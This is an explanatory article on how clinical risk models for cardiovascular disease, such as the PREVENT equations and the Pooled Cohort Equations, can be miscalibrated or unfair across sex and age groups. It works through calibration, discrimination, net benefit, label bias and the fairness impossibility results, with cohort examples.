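# Fairness of clinical risk models across sex and age groups when data are limited

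## What a clinical risk model recommends and how its accuracy is measured in a group

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years, from characteristics, called predictors, that a doctor knows or can measure. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to treat, test or refer, and guidelines often recommend one of these actions when the estimated risk is at or above a set threshold. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease alone, though very few published models of any kind have entered routine practice.

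A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong for one sex or age group. If it overestimates a group's risk, some patients take drugs they do not need, and if it underestimates the risk, some go without drugs that would help them. Fairness here mainly means that the estimates are about equally trustworthy in each group, though other definitions exist and some of them conflict. Researchers usually group patients by recorded sex, age band or both (for example, women aged 75 and over). Small groups are the most difficult because the data contain few heart attacks and strokes among their members.

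### From predictors to a recommendation

The PREVENT equations (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs), which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, are a typical example of how a risk model turns patient data into advice. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues developed them using data from 3.3 million US adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease, and tested them on another 3.3 million (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024). The basic version uses age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, kidney function, smoking, diabetes, and whether the patient takes a statin or blood pressure drugs. Women and men have separate equations.

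Many risk models share one piece of arithmetic. Each predictor X has a weight β, and the weighted values add up to a score, the linear predictor LP:

LP = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

estimated risk = exp(LP) / (1 + exp(LP))

Sex can enter this sum as a single term. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example a model for the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, in which being a woman adds 0.544 to LP. This multiplies a woman's odds of death by exp(0.544), or about 1.7, whatever her age or blood pressure. The model therefore gives every other predictor the same weight in both sexes. Separate equations, as in PREVENT, let each weight differ between women and men, which statisticians call an interaction. However, the women's weights then have to come from the women's data alone.

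*Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the risks that the equations predict for hypothetical patients. For an otherwise average 50-year-old woman, the predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease (here heart attack, stroke or heart failure) rises from 1.4% at a systolic pressure of 90 to 8.2% at 200. For a man of the same age, it rises from 2.3% to 11.9%. The 2025 US blood pressure guideline uses a 7.5% threshold for starting medication, which a man with average risk factors reaches at 63 and a woman at 68.

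A lower risk estimate for women of 65 than for men of 65 is correct if the women have events less often. The estimates are wrong only if they differ from how often patients in each group actually have events.

Statin decisions use different thresholds and a narrower outcome, which includes heart attack and stroke but not heart failure. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the 2026 US guideline recommends lipid-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5% and calls them reasonable between 3% and 5%, after a discussion between doctor and patient. From 10% it recommends a high-intensity statin. A patient's risk estimate is therefore lower for the statin decision than for the blood pressure decision, and checking the accuracy of the blood pressure estimate does not establish the accuracy of the statin estimate.

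### Building a model, checking it, and justifying different advice

Researchers estimate a model's weights from patients whose predictors and outcomes are known. They need enough patients, because a flexible model fitted to a small sample also learns chance patterns that do not recur (overfitting). Collins and colleagues showed this with data on 20,207 trauma patients from a clinical trial. They drew subsets of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each with 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. On a common accuracy score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model fitted to all the patients reached 0.815. Models fitted to small subsets scored from 0.7 to just under 1 when tested on the same patients used to estimate their weights. A good score in the development data is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate in new patients, especially when the development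 sample is small.

Researchers check a finished model by applying it, unchanged, to patients whose data were not used to build it and comparing its estimates with outcomes (external validation). The data have to represent the patients in question. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large research cohort that covers only people aged 40 to 69 and so cannot show how a model performs in a patient of 35 or 80, however many participants it has. They also ask for results in key subgroups as well as overall, and Collins and colleagues say researchers should examine groups defined by sex, among others.

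Justifying different advice for a group requires evidence beyond the accuracy of its risk estimates. An accurate estimate of 6% for a woman of 78 does not show how far a statin would lower that risk, or how often it would harm her. Randomised trials measure these effects, and the statin thresholds rest partly on them. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a short summary of the guideline, cites trials in people without prior cardiovascular disease in which the benefit of statins exceeded the harm at ten-year event rates of 3% or more. It also gives the more practical reason that PREVENT estimates run about 40% to 50% below those of the older US equations, so a threshold of 3% now selects about as many adults as 5% did before. Neither reason supports a separate threshold for women or older people, which would require evidence that benefits or harms at the same risk differ between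 the groups, or that patients in them weigh the two differently.

### The measures and what each one misses

In a group of N patients, let p be a patient's estimated risk and y the outcome, which is 1 with the event and 0 without it. A threshold t divides the patients into four classes. True positives (TP) have p at or above t and have the event, while false positives (FP) have p at or above t and no event. False negatives (FN) have p below t and have the event, while true negatives (TN) have p below t and no event. The formulas below follow *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), and logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)).

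| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (c-statistic, AUC) | Among all pairs of one patient with the event and one without, the share in which the patient with the event has the higher p | 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ranking |
| O/E ratio | Σy / Σp | Above 1 the model underestimates risk, below 1 it overestimates it |
| Calibration slope | β in logit P(y = 1) = α + β × logit(p) | Below 1 the estimates are too extreme, above 1 too similar |
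| Calibration curve | Proportion with y = 1 among patients with estimated risk p, plotted against p | Above the diagonal the model underestimates risk at that level |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of patients with the event who lie at or above the threshold |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of patients without the event who lie below it |
| Net benefit | TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t) | True positives per patient, less a charge for false positives |

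Discrimination, which the c-statistic measures, depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the c-statistic unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for cancer surgery.

The c-statistic is also a poor tool for comparing groups because it depends on the mix of patients, and patients who differ widely in risk are easier to rank. In external validation, the median c-statistic of PREVENT was 0.794 in women and 0.757 in men, but this does not show that the equations work better for women. For the same reason, the c-statistic tends to be lower within a narrow age band, where age differences are too small to help much in ranking patients.

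Calibration concerns the level of the estimates, and one number seldom describes it fully. When Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack model on 38,642 patients, the O/E ratio was nearly perfect at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. The model was about right for the many patients at low risk but overestimated risks above 20%. In a second example, a model for the recurrence of breast cancer, the slope was fairly good at 1.10, but the O/E ratio was 1.27. A smooth calibration curve shows both kinds of error. Many researchers instead plot ten points, one for each tenth of the patients. In the heart attack data, nine of the points lay below a risk of 20% and the last averaged everyone above it, so the plot did not show the worst of the error.

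Where an error falls on the calibration curve matters as much as its size. Overestimating a risk of 40% rarely changes what a doctor does, because the patient is already far above any threshold. The heart attack model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where Riley and colleagues expect decisions to be made, and they conclude that it might still be useful.

Sensitivity, specificity and net benefit are all calculated at a chosen risk threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 of 894 women as high risk. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 had a benign one. Sensitivity was therefore 414/434, or 0.95, and specificity was 296/460, or 0.64.

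Net benefit adds a price. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation from a risk of 10% upwards accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so a false positive costs one ninth of a true positive:

414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.443

Performing the extensive operation on all 894 women would give a net benefit of 0.428, and performing it on none would give 0. The model's advantage over performing it on all of them is equivalent to about 14 more true positives per 1,000 women.

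ADNEX had an O/E ratio of 1.23 in these women. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its calibration, the ranking of the women did not change and net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444, but sensitivity rose to 0.98 and specificity dropped to 0.42. A gap in sensitivity between women and men can thus come entirely from miscalibration in one group, which is a reason to check calibration in each group before interpreting the gap.

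### An overall ratio of 1.00 with errors in both groups

Suppose that researchers check a model in 10,000 patients, 8,000 men and 2,000 women, with an average estimated risk of 10% in both sexes.

| Group | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8,000 | 800 | 840 | 1.05 |
| Women | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

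The overall ratio is a perfect 1.00, even though the ratio is 1.05 for men and 0.80 for women. It is the average of the two group ratios, weighted by expected events: 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 1.00. Men account for four fifths of the expected events, so an error of 0.05 among them offsets an error of 0.20 in the opposite direction among women.

If the ratio in each group is the same at every level of risk, a woman with an estimate of 9% has a real risk of 7.2%, so the model wrongly puts her above the 7.5% threshold. The same happens to every woman with an estimate between 7.5% and 9.4%. For men, the model underestimates risk and wrongly puts some of them below the threshold, but only those in a much narrower range of estimates, from 7.1% to 7.5%.

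Errors of this kind occur in practice, and their pattern depends on the model. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compares three sets of equations in the same 63,845 Chinese men and 15,652 Chinese women. The older US equations (PCE) overestimated risk by 35% in men and 15% in women. China-PAR, a Chinese model, had an error of 18% in men and 48% in women. PREVENT underestimated risk by 29% in men and was close to accurate in women. These figures don't support a general rule about which sex a model predicts less accurately, so each model has to be checked in each population.

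### Why events set the precision

An O/E ratio from a sample is itself an estimate. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give a formula for sample size that, turned round, yields the standard error of its logarithm. With φ for the proportion of patients who have the event:

SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ) / (N × φ))

N × φ is the number of events. When events are uncommon, 1 − φ is close to 1, so the ratio's precision depends almost entirely on the number of events. For the 2,000 women above, with 160 events, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.93, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their ratio of 0.80. If the same 160 events had occurred among 20,000 women at a tenth of the risk, the interval would still be 0.69 to 0.93. For the men, with 840 events, the interval is 0.98 to 1.12, so their ratio of 1.05 could be due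 to chance.

The Chinese data show the same mechanism. For the older US equations, the O/E ratio was 0.65 in men (0.63 to 0.67) and 0.85 in women (0.77 to 0.93), so the women's interval is about three times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The cohort had four times as many men as women, which alone would make the women's interval twice as wide. A lower event rate among the women would explain the rest.

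Dividing a group by both sex and age leaves few events in each cell. At the average ten-year risks that Krishnan and colleagues calculated, a cell of 400 women would have two expected events at age 35 (0.5% risk), 12 at 57 (3%) and 60 at 77 (15%). Even if the model were exactly right, the interval around an O/E ratio of 1.00 would run from 0.57 to 1.75 at age 57, so the model could still be seriously overestimating or underestimating risk as far as the data could show. At 77 the interval would run from 0.79 to 1.26. With only two events, the formula for the interval no longer works. The model is therefore hardest to check in the youngest women, and harder to check in them than in men of the same age, whose risk is higher.

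Estimating a calibration curve takes even more events, because they are spread across the whole range of risk. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and made the model correct by construction. Even so, among patients with an estimated risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from 0 to about 30%. The number of events needed depends on the measure and on how precise it must be for the decision at hand.

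### Sex and age as recorded variables

In most medical records, sex is a single field with two usual values. It generally reflects an entry made at birth or at registration, and some patients have since changed it. The field does not include hormone levels, pregnancies, menopause or hormone treatment, and it does not separate sex from gender, meaning the different ways women and men live, work and receive care. All of these can affect the risk of an event or the chance that a doctor diagnoses it. The 0.544 that the heart attack model adds for women may combine the effects of biology, later treatment and unrecorded risk factors, and the number alone does not show how much each contributes. For transgender and intersex patients, it is also unclear whether to use the women's or the men's equation.

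Some of the missing information is specific to women. Khan and Eaton list preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and premature menopause among the factors doctors should weigh alongside a borderline PREVENT estimate. Two women with the same estimate can therefore differ in risk, and an O/E ratio for all women together would not show this difference.

PREVENT treats age as a continuous variable. Age bands are used when researchers report accuracy by group or guidelines set rules by age. A band from 60 to 69 can include patients on both sides of a treatment threshold. With average risk factors, a woman passes a predicted risk of 5% at 63 and 7.5% at 68, and a man passes 7.5% at 63 and 10% at 67. If a model overestimates risk at 60 and underestimates it at 69, the errors can cancel and give the band an O/E ratio of 1.00. Bands also put women of 69 and 70 in different groups,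 although their risk is almost the same, and studies that use different cut-offs are hard to compare.

Plotting calibration as a smooth curve against age avoids these losses and uses events at neighbouring ages to inform the estimate at each age, though the curve is still imprecise where events are few. Another problem with open-ended bands is that the average age within them can differ between the sexes. Women live longer, so the women in a band of 75 and over are often older than the men. PREVENT stops at 79, so it covers only ages 75 to 79 in that band.

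## Why one model and one threshold can serve groups unequally

A risk model can fail a sex or age group because its estimates are wrong for that group, or because the threshold suits the group badly even though the estimates are right. Wrong estimates have several causes, and adding more patients of the same kind to the dataset does not remove these causes unless researchers also change the model or the data.

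### How a group's estimates go wrong

Researchers fit a model by choosing the weights that bring its estimates closest to the outcomes across all patients in the data. Each patient counts once, so the largest group has the most influence. Suppose that a model has no term for sex, and that four in five patients with a certain age, blood pressure and cholesterol are men. If 10% of these men and 6% of these women go on to have an event, the best single estimate is

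0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 6% = 9.2%

The 9.2% estimate is 0.8 percentage points too low for the men and 3.2 points too high for the women, which puts the women above the 7.5% threshold when their actual risk of 6% is below it. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 9.2%.

One example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending without taking sex into account. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five.

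A term for sex corrects this error on average. Logistic regression, fitted in the usual way, makes observed and expected events equal in every group that has its own term, so the O/E ratio for women in the development data is exactly 1.00. The ratio may not be 1.00 for women under 50, or for women with diabetes, unless those groups also have their own terms.

A model without interaction terms also makes errors when a predictor has a stronger effect in one group than in another. *Prediction of Five-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in People with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a cohort in Nanjing, China, in which several predictors interacted with sex, each raising the event rate by a smaller factor in women than in men. If a model used one weight per predictor for both sexes, that weight would fall between the value for women and the value for men. The model would therefore overestimate risk in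 women with many risk factors and underestimate it in women with few. The women's O/E ratio could still be 1.00, but their calibration slope would be below 1.

Sex and age can interact with each other as well. If a model has one term for sex and one for age group, the scores of the four groups are tied together:

LP(young women) = LP(young men) + LP(old women) − LP(old men)

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, illustrate this constraint with an artificial example. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have the outcome, while none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. If a model of this form classifies the young men, old women and old men correctly, it must give the young women a high score too, so it is wrong about all 24 of them. No model of this form can classify all four groups correctly, and the one with the fewest errors misclassifies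 the smallest group. A model without sex and age would make 50 errors, but none among the young women.

Their real example, a model for sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients, is less dramatic. Adding sex and age group to the model lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% in women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% in men under 30. With 123 women and 49 men in those groups, that means wrong predictions for about three more women and one or two more men. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in test data, but the groups are too small to establish how large the harm is.

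Omitting a predictor harms a model most in the group whose risk depends most on that predictor. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* found that a model with only age and sex had a c-statistic of about 0.80 in adults under 70. In older patients, it ranked people much less well than models that also included their illnesses. Two women of 80 can differ greatly in health, but a model limited to age and sex gives both the same estimate. If half of such women have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 30%, an estimate of 20% for all of them produces an O/E ratio of 1.00. With a treatment threshold of 15%, all of them would get the treatment, including the half whose real risk is only 10%.

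### Outcomes that the records miss

Researchers can detect all these errors by comparing the estimates with outcomes in enough detail, but they cannot detect errors in the outcome data this way. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women than in men, a model fitted to their records will underestimate women's risk, yet it will appear accurate in a validation study that uses the same kind of records.

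Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The upper limit of normal is about twice as high in men as in women. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,126 consecutive patients with suspected heart attacks or unstable angina at an Edinburgh hospital that used one limit for both sexes. With a more sensitive test and separate limits, diagnoses of the main type of heart attack rose from 11% to 22% of women (55 to 111) and from 19% to 21% of men (117 to 131).

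If a model predicted exactly the 55 heart attacks recorded among women, its ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) would be 1.00 using the hospital's records. Using the newer diagnosis, which counts 111 heart attacks, the ratio would be 111/55, or 2.0. For men, the ratio using the newer diagnosis would be only 1.1.

The sensitive test with a single lower limit found 80 cases in women, which accounts for 25 of the 56 extra diagnoses. The women's own limit added the other 31. The extra cases look real because 25% of the women with these new diagnoses died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24% of the women whom the old test had identified and 4% of those without a heart attack.

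Other evidence suggests the problem is smaller with current tests. Bima (2025), in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, found that a uniform limit gave similar sensitivity and specificity in both sexes. Separate limits changed the diagnosis of only 12 women and 15 men, or 0.4% of patients. The size of the bias therefore depends on which test hospitals used when the records were made, and it is more likely to affect cohorts that began many years ago.

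Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, demonstrated this type of error, known as label bias, with US survey data on 18,000 people. The survey recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and included a blood test. A model trained on the doctors' diagnoses underestimated how common diabetes really was in every ethnic group, and most of all in Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though ethnicity was one of its predictors. The comparison was possible only because everyone had the blood test, and most cohorts have no second measurement of the outcome.

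Treatment can distort the outcome too. Among patients whom the old test had identified in the Edinburgh study, 85% of the men and 60% of the women left hospital with a statin. If doctors treat men more often, the men's event rate falls below what it would be without treatment, and a model fitted to the records underestimates men's untreated risk. Such differences in treatment are common. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 29 patient series that adjusted for other characteristics, and 25 of them reported a significant difference in treatment between the sexes. This count does not show how large the differences were.

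### The same risk with a different balance of benefit and harm

Even perfect estimates do not make a single threshold right for everyone. Suppose that a drug prevents a fraction λ of events, and that its side effects are as bad, per patient treated, as h events. Treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk times λ is greater than h, so the threshold should be

t = h / λ

With λ = 0.25 and h = 0.02, the threshold is 8%. If the side effects are 50% worse in older patients, their threshold rises to 12%. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a more general formula and also conclude that one threshold gives the best decision for each person only if the harms and benefits are the same for everyone.

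Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues (2020), in *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*, estimated the ten-year cardiovascular risk above which the benefit of statins exceeds their harm for people aged 40 to 75 in 186 countries. They compared the cardiovascular events that low or moderate doses prevent with the harms the drugs may cause, including diabetes, muscle disease and cataracts, and weighted each outcome by how strongly people in a survey wanted to avoid it. They required benefit to exceed harm in at least 60% of 100,000 simulations. From the youngest to the oldest group, the median threshold across countries rose from 14% to 18.5% in men and from 19% to 22% in women. The threshold rose with age because the harms become more frequent.

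According to the summary of the 2026 US guideline, trials found more benefit than harm starting at an event rate of 3%, far below these thresholds. The level of the threshold is uncertain because it depends heavily on which harms the analysis includes and where the figures come from. When Yebyo and colleagues took treatment effects only from randomised trials, the medians fell to 11–15% in men and 15–18% in women. The gap between the sexes was more stable, at 3 to 5 percentage points in both analyses, but it also comes from a model, not from a trial that compared thresholds.

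*Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* proposes setting thresholds from the distribution of risk within each age and sex group, so that people whose risk is high for their age and sex start statins earlier. This would tend to give a lower threshold to low-risk groups such as younger women, whereas Yebyo and colleagues give women a higher one. Anyone calling for sex-specific thresholds therefore needs to explain the reason for them.

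### Unequal error rates from a perfectly calibrated score

Researchers often look for unfairness by comparing sensitivity and false-positive rates (1 − specificity) between groups. Both can differ widely even when a model has none of the faults above. Suppose a model predicts a risk of either 5% or 20%, these predictions match the actual risks in both age groups, and the treatment threshold is 10%. The model predicts the higher risk for 10% of younger patients and 60% of older patients.

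| Per 1,000 patients | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Score 20%, event | 20 | 120 |
| Score 20%, no event | 80 | 480 |
| Score 5%, event | 45 | 20 |
| Score 5%, no event | 855 | 380 |
| Sensitivity | 20/65 = 31% | 120/140 = 86% |
| False-positive rate | 80/935 = 9% | 480/860 = 56% |

The score misses most of the younger patients who have an event and leads to treatment for more than half of the older patients who do not have one. But two patients with the same score have the same risk and get the same advice, whatever their age. The error rates differ only because more of the older patients are at high risk.

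Making the sensitivities equal would require decisions that go against some patients' interests. To reach 86% in the younger group, doctors would have to treat 714 of the 900 younger patients whose risk is 5%, half the threshold. Net benefit in that group would fall from 0.011 to −0.029, which is worse than treating nobody. Alternatively, doctors could lower sensitivity in the older group to 31% by withholding treatment from 385 of the 600 older patients whose risk is 20%.

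Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found the same effect in their diabetes data, where screening is worthwhile at a risk of 1.5% or higher. At that threshold, the model missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. With thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, it would miss 0.7% of those with diabetes in each group. However, some White patients would then be screened when it was not worthwhile for them, and some Asian patients would miss worthwhile screening.

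### Two impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that explains why the error rates differ. Let π be the proportion of a group who have the event, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the proportion with the event among patients at or above the threshold. Then

false-positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV but different π, they cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, unless PPV is 100% or the model identifies no true cases. In the example, PPV is 20% in both age groups, while π is 6.5% in the younger group and 14% in the older. Even if the sensitivities were equal, the false-positive rate would be 2.3 times as high in the older group.

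Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that does not involve a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Patients who have the event have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who do not have the event have the same average score in both groups.

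All three can hold only if the groups have the same event rate or if prediction is perfect, meaning that every patient's risk is known to be 0 or 1. The proof is short. Let a be the average score of patients with the event and b the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its event rate, so π = πa + (1 − π)b, which rearranges to

π/(1 − π) = b/(1 − a)

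If a and b are the same in both groups, then π must be the same too. The only exception is a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the two-score example, the average score of patients with the event is 9.6% in the younger group and 17.9% in the older.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions cannot all hold, even approximately, unless the event rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement. Cardiovascular risk rises so steeply with age that event rates differ widely between age groups, so the conditions could all approximately hold across these groups only if prediction were nearly perfect.

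### Why the c-statistic falls within an age band

A wide age range makes ranking easy, because many pairs consist of an older patient with the event and a younger one without it. Within a narrow band age no longer helps, and a rough formula shows how much this can lower the c-statistic. If a calibrated model predicts a fairly rare event, and the linear predictor follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

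c ≈ Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1.2, the c-statistic is 0.80. If age accounts for two thirds of the variance of the linear predictor, s falls to 0.69 among patients of the same age, and the c-statistic falls to 0.69 as well, although every estimate is still correct.

Cohort data are consistent with this. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites Pennells and colleagues' analysis of coronary heart disease studies, in which the c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

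A low c-statistic can also have causes other than patient mix. *Validation of a risk prediction tool for coronary heart disease* tested a tool that did not include age in US nurses. The c-statistic was 0.71 in women of 55 and under and 0.59 in those over 70. Because the tool did not use age, the narrow age range can't explain the decline. The risk factors may have weaker effects in older women, or older women may differ less in the risk factors the tool uses. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, a change in the c-statistic can result from the patient mix or wrong weights, and the statistic alone can't distinguish between them.

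### When a difference between groups can be interpreted

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain when a gap in performance between groups is a sign of a faulty model. They ask whether the best possible model, one that gives the true risk for any set of predictor values, would perform equally well in each group. This is not guaranteed in any of the situations they examine. The best model does, however, have the same calibration curve in every group if it takes group membership into account. A model that ignores membership achieves this only if patients with the same predictor values have the same risk in every group.

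A gap can therefore be interpreted only after accounting for differences in patient mix. Pfohl and colleagues do this by reweighting the whole population so that a chosen variable, such as estimated risk, has the same distribution as in the group. Each patient's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of the variable belongs to the group. If the model still performs differently in the group than in the weighted population, the variable does not explain the gap.

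| How the groups differ | What to match to explain the gap |
|---|---|
| Only in their predictor values, with the same risk at the same values | The predictors |
| Only in how common the event is, with the same predictor values among patients with the event and among those without it | The outcome, if the model ignores group membership |
| In the risk at the same predictor values | The estimated risk, if the model is the best possible for each group |

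In the two-score example, weighting the whole population to match the younger patients' scores would give 10% of the weight to patients with a score of 20%. Sensitivity in the weighted population would then be 31%, the same as in the younger group, so the difference in scores explains the whole gap. If the younger patients with a score of 20% had a risk of 12%, the two sensitivities would still differ after weighting.

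The method needs care when age is a predictor, because nobody outside the 70 to 74 age band has the same predictor values as the patients in it. Matching on all predictors would compare the band with itself and find no difference, however bad the model was. Matching on estimated risk avoids this, because patients outside the band can have the same estimate as patients in it.

The test has two other limits, which apply to both sexes and all ages. A poorly fitted model can pass it, because reweighting does not separate errors a better model would avoid from unavoidable ones. The test also assumes that the data represent the patients for whom doctors will use the model. If a patient's chance of being in the data depends on both outcome and group, as it would if a registry missed more heart attacks in women than in men, a model can be calibrated in the data but wrong in practice. Pfohl and colleagues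 confirmed their theory with simulations and tried the method on US census data about income and health insurance, so its value for clinical models is still largely untested.

### The dispute over what to equalise

The case for equal error rates starts from the premise that a 50-year-old who will have a heart attack has as much claim to treatment as an 80-year-old who will have one. In the two-score example, the 50-year-old is far less likely to get it. Chouldechova is concerned with settings where a high score brings a penalty, such as a longer sentence. A higher false-positive rate then means that more people in one group are punished for something they would not have done. In medicine, a high score usually brings help, but treatment can still cause side effects in patients who would never have had an event.

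The objection to equal error rates is that they can leave every group worse off. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) give an example of a diabetes prevention programme, using data from UK Biobank. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people gives every ethnic group the same expected error rates. This narrowed the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, but only by harming both. In the journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that common fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are worse on every count than some available alternative. The objection seems decisive for age groups because their risks differ so much.

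The justification for calibration in every group is simpler. An estimate of 8% should mean an 8% risk for both a woman of 45 and a man of 75, since otherwise a shared threshold unintentionally treats them differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this argument but consider calibration a weak guarantee. In the two-score example, a model could give every patient their group's average risk, which is 6.5% for younger patients and 14% for older ones. It would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but every older patient and no younger patient would get the treatment. Calibration also doesn't protect against outcomes that are missing from the records.

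Net benefit in every group takes account of what the model's errors do to decisions. The coarse model just described would lower it from 0.011 to 0 in the younger group and from 0.067 to 0.044 in the older. Ordinary net benefit is hard to compare between groups, however, because treating nobody scores 0 in each of them, even if one has far more disease. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the group's starting position:

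subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the fraction of events that treatment prevents. The measure equals 1 when the disease places no burden on the group. Their diabetes model, developed in 477,558 people, raised it from 0.9380 to 0.9435 in Asian participants and from 0.9801 to 0.9808 in white participants, so both groups gained and the gap narrowed. Using this measure as a target requires a threshold and a treatment effect for each group, which is a weakness because experts can disagree about these values by more than the groups differ, as they do about statin thresholds.

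Others would judge a model by its result for the worst-off group, because they think health care should first help those with the greatest burden. When resources are unlimited, this does not conflict with seeking the highest net benefit in every group, because the best available model for each group also gives the worst-off group its best result. The two aims conflict when there isn't enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined lung cancer screening with scans for at most 3% of people. Among the efficient ways of allocating the scans, subgroup net benefit in the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000 people, while overall net benefit varied by only 0.8, so favouring the most deprived reduced overall net benefit only slightly.

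The same rule is harder to defend when applied to age. The oldest group nearly always has the highest event rate, so it would get scarce treatment first, even though preventing a death at 50 usually saves more years of life than preventing one at 85. A small group with few events may also appear to be the worst off purely by chance.

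## What large cohort studies find by sex and age

In the largest studies of cardiovascular models, each group has thousands of events, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap in model performance between groups. The gap could still reflect differences in patient mix, or patients who die of something else first, start treatment during follow-up or have events that doctors miss. A gap affects care only if it moves people across a treatment threshold, and many gaps do not.

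### Two scores in millions of patients

*Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested two scores in three datasets. CHARGE-AF estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), the older US equations, estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The largest dataset, Explorys, pools US medical records. In Explorys, the CHARGE-AF test included 4.75 million patients and 196,252 new cases of atrial fibrillation, and the PCE test included 3.66 million patients and 346,159 heart attacks or strokes. The other two datasets, from UK Biobank and a New England hospital network, each had between 7,000 and 11,000 events per score.

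| Score and group in Explorys | Age | c-statistic (95% interval) | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF, both sexes | 45–54 | 0.721 (0.716–0.726) | 1.22 (1.20–1.25) |
| CHARGE-AF, both sexes | 85–90 | 0.566 (0.556–0.577) | 0.42 (0.37–0.47) |
| PCE, white women | 40–49 | 0.655 (0.649–0.660) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) |
| PCE, white women | 70–79 | 0.580 (0.577–0.582) | 0.47 (0.46–0.49) |

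The c-statistic fell with age in all three datasets, and at ages 85 to 90 CHARGE-AF ranked patients little better than chance. Restricting the analysis to a narrow age band lowers the c-statistic, but the two PCE bands are equally wide, so their width does not explain the decline. The PCE slopes were worst at both ends of the age range and above 0.7 in between.

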